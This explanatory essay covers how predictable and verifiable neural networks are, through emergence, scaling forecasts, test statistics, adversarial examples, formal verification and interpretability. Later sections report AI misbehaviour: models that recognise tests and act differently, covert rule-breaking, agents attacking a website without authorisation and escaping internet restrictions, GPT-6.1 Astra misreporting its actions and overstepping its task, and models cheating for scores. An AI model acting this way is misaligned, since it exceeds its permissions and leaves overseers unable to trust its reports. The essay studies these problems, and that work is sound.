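In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which small models fail almost completely and large ones succeed. They called abilities that appear only in the larger models emergent, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

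The best-known reply is that the jump comes from how answers are scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used arithmetic as their main example. If the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^5$.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
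|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

As the chance $p$ of getting each digit right rises, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays low at first and then climbs quickly. Small tests make this climb look more sudden, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums and appear to have no ability.

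Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing scores: matching the right answer exactly, or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

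All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every abrupt improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used gradual scores on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, such as the probability the model gave the right option. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still treats abrupt improvement on particular tasks as hard to predict.

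All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is simply wrong. If the underlying probability improves smoothly, however, a developer can forecast that first and then convert it into the harsher score. OpenAI did something similar for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It fitted the formula

$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

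to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its forecasts were good for five of them. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method works only if the small models solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. This is a serious limitation, since a new ability would show up on problems that no small model can solve. I think the mirage argument is right about most of the published jumps, but it is little help in forecasting abilities that can't be detected in small models.

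Some trends reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but performance improved again with GPT-4. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

### How often task scores follow a curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined one of several groups' claims that task scores follow a simple curve when plotted against loss. In the data behind that claim, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

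The text used to measure the loss also mattered. The team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when the loss was measured on ordinary web pages, but C4 looked better when it was measured on program code. A developer using small experiments to pick training data could therefore pick the wrong collection.

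Seemingly small differences in method also had large effects. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, and three of them showed different trends there. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. The second project found no trend on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, apparently because its models' losses were too similar to show one.

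The 39% comes from one project's models and tasks, so it is not a universal rate. Lourie and colleagues also note that better methods might make these forecasts more reliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, supports this. Instead of looking for a formula, the team trained a neural network on the records of many openly available models to continue the curves. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked for families of models it had not been trained on. The best available predictor of a learned system may therefore be another learned system, which explains no more than the first.

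### How recent forecasts have fared

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

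Extrapolating from GPT-5 to February 2026, six months later, gives nearly 7 hours at the slower rate and nearly 15 at the faster one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. The faster, more recent trend was therefore closer, but METR calculated its 89-day doubling time partly from models released after GPT-5, and in March 2026 METR corrected a fault that had inflated recent values by up to 20%.

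The forecast soon depends more on the choice of trend than on anything else. Over a year, doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by 17, doubling every four months (Anthropic's later estimate) by 8, and doubling every 196 days by less than 4. It has also become hard to check which trend is right. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and says its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

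Human judgement has been less accurate than extrapolation and has usually underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event proves little, but the participants also underestimated scores on several standard benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

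### Predicting a single answer

Users cannot tell from any of these forecasts whether a particular request will succeed. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, and the horizon does not show which ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about test scores. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but that average does not distinguish its chance of solving the easiest problem from its chance of solving the hardest.

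Their alternative is to rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. In one classic puzzle, someone moves a marble while a girl is away, and the solver has to say where she will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the questions by following written instructions. The team used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and tested 15 models on them.

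The simplest prediction compares two lists of numbers. If a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question requires (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail, because it has only a 2 on the second scale, where the question requires a 4. The team got better predictions by training a small program, called an assessor, on the ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. Given the ratings of a new question, the assessor estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

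Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks matters most here, since a predictor can do well on familiar ones by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor beat predictors that worked directly from the text of the question, including fine-tuned language models, and that its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. However, a predictor can beat the alternatives and still be wrong too often for a hospital or a bank to rely on it.

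Even an imperfect predictor can be useful. Suppose a model answers 80% of a company's questions correctly, and an assessor can split the questions into two groups. The first group contains three quarters of the questions, and the model gets 95% of them right. It gets only 35% right in the second group. If the company sends the second group to its staff, the model's error rate on the questions it still answers falls from 20% to 5%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before the model has written anything. Other researchers look for signs of likely failure in the network's internal activity.

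These methods predict whether a model's answer will be right, so they only apply to questions that have a right answer. They don't predict what the model will write. The only general way to find that out is to run the model, and on an ordinary server a second run may give a different answer.

### Short programs that nobody can predict

An obvious objection is that hand-written programs can be just as unpredictable. The logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory, needs only one line of code:

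$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Starting from 0.2, the program gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. After 20 steps it reaches 0.82, but if it starts from 0.200001, it reaches 0.03. Small differences roughly double at each step, so knowing the starting value to ten decimal places is almost no help in predicting the result after 40 steps. Someone who knows the program perfectly still has to run it to find the thousandth value, and a computer that rounds differently will give another answer. Turing's small program for the Manchester computer was unpredictable to outsiders in a similar way.

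Source code can support general statements about what a program will and won't do without anyone running it, even though it often doesn't help predict a particular output. The program here repeatedly replaces $x$ with $4x(1-x)$. For any $x$ between 0 and 1, $x(1-x)$ is between 0 and ¼, so the next value is also between 0 and 1. A sequence that starts in that range therefore stays there, however long the program runs. The code also shows that 0.2 and 0.8 lead to the same sequence after the first step, and that the program never opens a file or sends a message.

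Anyone who has all the weights of a language model can run it on any input. A few general predictions are also easy. The probabilities of the next token add up to 1, and the number of operations depends only on the length of the text. ECMWF's learned weather model cannot forecast negative rain, because its developers ended the network with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. All of these predictions follow from parts that people wrote. The weights contain no explicit rule for when to recommend a drug. To find out whether a model will ever recommend one to a patient with severe bleeding, someone has to test it on many cases or try to prove something about the network as a whole.

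Reading source code does not always show what a program will do either. For example, a program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. This takes only a few lines of code, but mathematicians have not proved that it stops for every starting number. Large programs are also too long for anyone to hold in mind, so their developers rely heavily on tests, though they can usually narrow down which code they need to read. A programmer who wants to know whether a bank's software could ever transfer a negative amount can find the code that handles transfers, see what calls it, and ignore most of the rest.

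## Testing a learned system and proving things about it

Suppose a shop charges £5 to deliver a parcel of up to 20 kg and £15 for a heavier one. The program that works out the charge has two branches, and a programmer can test it with a 10 kg parcel, a 30 kg parcel and one of exactly 20 kg. One test can stand for a whole branch, because the program runs the same instructions for an 11 kg parcel as for a 10 kg one. This reasoning can fail, for instance if a branch contains a division that goes wrong for one particular weight, but a programmer can read the code and look for such cases.

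A neural network runs the same multiplications on every input, so a single test executes nearly all its code but reveals little about other inputs. Its relu units are the closest things it has to branches, since each is either on or off for a given input. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than anyone could test. Some researchers tried a looser measure, the share of units that at least one test switches on. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test suites designed to raise this share detected fewer defects.

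### What 10,000 clean trials show

Testing a network is more like polling voters than like checking branches. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses |
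|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 300 times in a million uses. That rate may be fine for a photo album, but it is far too high for aircraft controls, where the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The same arithmetic applies to hand-written software, which is why aviation engineers also review the code and the process that produced it.

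The calculation also assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the system will meet in use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 10,000. If the situations in the test differ from those in use, a larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the difference.

### Shortcuts

A network can pass a test by relying on a clue that goes with the right answer in the test data but not elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018).

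Researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% were. The network's score was the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

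This is probably because the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than all the others, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the first test.

Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to control how common pneumonia was at each institution. When they made it ten times as common at one as at the other, the shortcut raised the network's score on the familiar hospitals but not its score in Indiana. Adding more test images from the same two hospitals could not have revealed this, but one set from a third was enough.

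### Inputs that someone has chosen

Random tests also miss adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for the slight changes to an input that make a network fail.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why tiny changes to an input can have large effects. Take a unit that adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker changes every colour value by 0.03, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, by a total of $3{,}072 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 \approx 4.6$. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by less than 0.1. This is why a network can handle ordinary noise well and still fail badly under attack.

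In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on normal and attacked photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their ordinary network got 95.2% of the normal test photographs right, but only 3.5% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Training on attacked photographs raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on normal photographs to 87.3%. By 2024, after more than a decade of research on the problem, the best networks got about 74% right under this kind of attack.

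Language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, re-examined 12 published defences against prompts that make a model ignore its developers' rules or follow instructions hidden in a document. For most of the defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. The original tests had used attacks that did not adapt to the defence, but a real attacker would keep trying.

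### Equal scores and different networks

Two networks can have the same test score and still behave differently in use, as the counting and comparing networks for exclusive-or did on the input $(0.5, 0.5)$. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the same image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer could not have told from the ordinary test scores which copy would work best with a poor camera.

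Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had found an even larger gap in 2019. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training examples. The standard test rarely depended on word order, so its scores didn't reveal which copies used it.

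These models are small and old, and current language models would have no trouble with the doctor and the lawyer. The problem now affects users mainly when a developer replaces one model with another. A company may find that the new version matches the old one on every published benchmark but handles the company's unusual documents differently.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which is a problem because they may behave differently when tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had models classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the same ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, and human volunteers scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts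 of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though it is hard to say how much.

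Developers have responded by making tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers what it calls "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. It separately describes a way to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. A simulation based on real requests should be harder for the model to recognise as a test and closer to what it will be asked to do in use, at least while users keep asking for similar things.

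### Faults in the tests

A test can also be wrong about which answers are correct. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, was for a time the benchmark that companies quoted most often for coding. A model reads a description of a fault and edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experienced programmers screened the problems.

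In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, which its models had often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. According to Blockchain News, 35.5% of the audited problems had tests so strict that they rejected working solutions, and another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the description. In one problem, from a code-checking tool called pylint, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description did not mention, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

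The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for models, so the rest of the set probably has fewer faults. But the leading models' scores differed because of those difficult problems, and by then some of the differences may have come from whether a model happened to meet unstated requirements.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe models for knowledge of the benchmark and, as Blockchain News reports, found signs of contamination in every leading model it tested. This makes the first fault worse, because a model trained on the original repair may reproduce the name "get_annotation" and so beat a model that worked out the repair for itself. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability and stopped recommending it.

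A sound test can give very different results depending on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

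Simple mistakes add further uncertainty. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that the figure had changed to 2% a few hours later. The published rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Later that month OpenAI (2026) corrected some of Astra's scores on a medical benchmark because the test had been set up wrongly. The 2.2-point change in Astra's hallucination rate was more than 70 times the 0.03% limit that 10,000 trials without a failure would give, so statistical margins can be much too small.

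### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. The property that researchers have studied most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Let $x_0$ be an input, $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any of its numbers, and $f_c$ the network's score for category $c$, the correct one. The network is robust at $x_0$ if

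$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every other category } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i$$

The exclusive-or network is small enough to verify by hand. It computes $y = \mathrm{relu}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-1)$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$, and outputs 1 for the input $(1, 0)$. Suppose any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. The property to prove is that $y > 0.5$ whenever $x_1$ is within 0.1 of 1 and $x_2$ is within 0.1 of 0. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove it.

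The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network:

- $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, so $s$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The first unit therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.2.
- The output lies between $0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and $1.2 - 0 = 1.2$.

This doesn't prove the property, because 0.4 is below 0.5, but it doesn't disprove it either. The output can't be 0.4, because that would require the first unit to be at its lowest while the second was at its highest, and both depend on the same sum $s$. The method didn't account for that dependence because it replaced each unit with a separate range.

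Splitting the problem according to whether the second unit is on restores the connection:

- If $s \le 1$, the second unit is off and $y = s$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.
- If $s \ge 1$, the second unit is on and $y = s - 2(s-1) = 2 - s$, which also lies between 0.8 and 1.

The output is at least 0.8 in both cases, which proves the property. The same formulas prove it for every $\varepsilon$ below the exact limit of 0.25, whereas plain ranges can prove it only up to about 0.083. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the property is false, because the input $(1.3, 0.3)$ gives an output of 0.4.

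### How large a network anyone can verify

Each relu unit that might be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give the $2 \times 10^{90}$ mentioned earlier. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

Modern tools avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. When the second unit's input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output can never be above the straight line from $(-0.2, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.2)$, which has the height $(s - 0.8)/2$. Substituting this line for the unit gives

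$$y \ge s - 2 \times \frac{s - 0.8}{2} = 0.8$$

The two terms in $s$ cancel, and the property follows without splitting. This rarely happens in a larger network, so a verifier starts with lines like this one, splits only where the bounds are too loose, and stops when it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, the main verification competition, since 2021.

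Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 experimental networks for warning pilots of a collision, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could state properties that mattered. One was that the network would never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The researchers proved this for most of the networks, although some proofs took hours.

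Those networks are still among the problems at VNN-COMP, where tools usually have a few minutes for each question. The largest network in recent competitions is VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014 with 138 million weights. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because difficulty depends on how many units can switch within the allowed range, and a very small range leaves few. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights. The 8-billion-weight Llama model is about 100,000 times as large.

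Provable networks also tend to be less accurate. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues designed a network called SortNet to make proofs easier. It classified about 55% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and about 40% were proven to stay correctly classified under the 8-step changes that Madry had used. Networks without proofs classify more than 90% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

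A proof of robustness covers only a small region around each photograph in the test set, and a user's next photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding on a real computer could make a network violate a property that a verifier had supposedly proved.

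### Why ordinary software is easier to verify

In theory, networks should be easier to verify than ordinary programs. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. But a ReLU network of fixed size always finishes and has a finite number of cases, so a verifier with unlimited time could check them all.

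The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people have still verified important programs one at a time, and they can write a program so that it is easy to prove things about. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 they reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C did exactly what the specification required, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years.

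Testing has since supported the value of such proofs. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs to look for faults in compilers, and found more than 325. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no errors in the verified stages, though they found some in parts the proof did not cover.

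A proof about a hand-written program can proceed function by function, but a trained network has no such division. A kernel's specification is also easier to write, because engineers can define exactly how it should manage memory and permissions.

### Why nobody can yet prove that a model is helpful or honest

To prove something about a language model, a researcher needs a precisely defined set of inputs and a precise condition on the outputs, as there were for the collision networks. Helpfulness is not defined that precisely, because whether an answer helps depends on what the user wanted, and the prompt may describe that badly.

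"Honest" is even harder to define. It could mean that the model never states something it believes to be false, but there is no agreed way to express "believes" in terms of weights. It could also mean that everything the model states is true, but the correct answer to "Is my train on time?" depends on where the train is, which the network's inputs and weights do not determine.

Even a narrow rule is difficult to write out. One example is the rule that a model should never recommend a certain drug to a patient with severe bleeding. A doctor could call the bleeding "haemorrhage", give a blood count, or mention that the patient has needed four transfusions. The rule has to cover every such description, and there are about $10^{5107}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

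Training a second network to judge honesty would get around the problem of wording. But a proof that this network would rate every answer as honest would only be a proof about its ratings, and it can also rely on shortcuts and be fooled by adversarial examples.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An AI system would submit its plans with a proof that, according to a mathematical model of the world, they would not cause a specified harm. A small program could check each proof, so nobody would have to verify the network itself. This could work for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have good models. People disagree about how much further it could go, because a proof is only as reliable as the model it uses, and no one has a model that predicts how an email will affect the person who reads it.

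Engineers can already verify the ordinary code around a model. If that code denies an agent permission to transfer money, the restriction does not depend on the model's weights, and engineers can test or prove it as they would for other software. Developers rely on tests to check what the model does within its permissions.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model's release because of such tests. During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without authorisation. The company then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the permitted target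 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but the true rate may be higher than the measured 0%. After 100 clean runs, for instance, it could be as high as 3%. The result also applied to only one model in one kind of situation, and the next model in the series did worse on related measures.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

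NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was better in one respect: it showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off in safety work, and the model's persistence and overstepping may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily is more likely to look for a way around an obstacle. A test can measure both tendencies, but people at OpenAI had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for more persistence.

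OpenAI planned to keep the model's underlying network and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It later resumed training with internet access cut off, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The cutoff is a restriction in ordinary software, and it works whether or not the model has learned to stay within its task.

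GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The commentator thezvi reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so the release did not fully resolve the concern about honest reporting that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which made its good results on other tests harder to trust.

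Outside evidence is mixed. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models cheated to get a high score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the lowest rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, against 4.1% for two Claude models and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 25 scenarios, and one failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times. This measures those 25 situations well but covers few others.

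Early users were less impressed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that most feedback was negative and that the model often did more than the user had asked. Complaints collected by a blogger are a biased sample because satisfied users seldom write in. But these complaints come from real use, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for the same fault.

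## Reading the program that training produced

Tests can show that a model tends to do more than it was asked, but not what in the network produces that tendency. A programmer who found a similar fault in ordinary software would read the source code. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can read those too, but would learn very little from the numbers alone. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, therefore look at what a network computes while it runs.

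### Why single units are hard to read

An obvious first step is to run a network on many texts and note which ones activate a particular unit. In a language model, these texts often have little in common, because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and so has to spread each concept across several of them.

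Two units can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own pattern of values:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1 | 0 |
| Income tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Text in French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect rabbits by multiplying the two values by the rabbit pattern, adding the results and applying relu. This gives 1 for rabbits and 0 for the other two concepts, since relu turns −0.5 into 0. The same method works for each concept, and fails only when two appear together. A text about taxing rabbits would produce the values (0.5, 0.87), and the rabbit and tax detectors would each give 0.5 instead of 1. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so the network loses little accuracy by sharing units. But a researcher who looks only at unit 1 will see it change for rabbits, tax and French.

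### Tracing an answer through the network

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by building a more readable copy of part of the model. They first record what goes into and comes out of its feed-forward layers on a large amount of text. They then train a second network to reproduce those outputs with a much larger set of units, called features, most of which have to stay off at any moment. Roughly, its loss is

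$$L = \sum (\text{original output} - \text{copied output})^2 + \lambda \times \text{feature activity}$$

The squared error keeps the copy accurate. The penalty on activity, whose size $\lambda$ the researchers choose, keeps most features at zero. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest copy had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active on each token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

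For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activity by the strength of the connection. They hold the attention pattern fixed so that these contributions add up. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program discards the weaker features. It can usually remove about 90% of all the features while reducing the behaviour explained by only a fifth. The features and connections that remain form a diagram called an attribution graph.

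A graph is only a hypothesis, because the copy may reach the same outputs in a different way than the original model does. To check it, the researchers change the activity of some features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

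### How a model adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method that few people would write down. Two groups of features work at the same time:

| Path | What the features respond to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither is enough alone, but 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

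The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because no single feature can recognise a sum directly. Suppose one feature had to respond whenever two digits add up to 5. Its input is a contribution $u$ from the first digit plus a contribution $v$ from the second, and

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both give a positive input, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must too, so the feature will respond to a wrong sum. A single weighted sum cannot compute exclusive-or for much the same reason, and adding a layer in between solves both problems.

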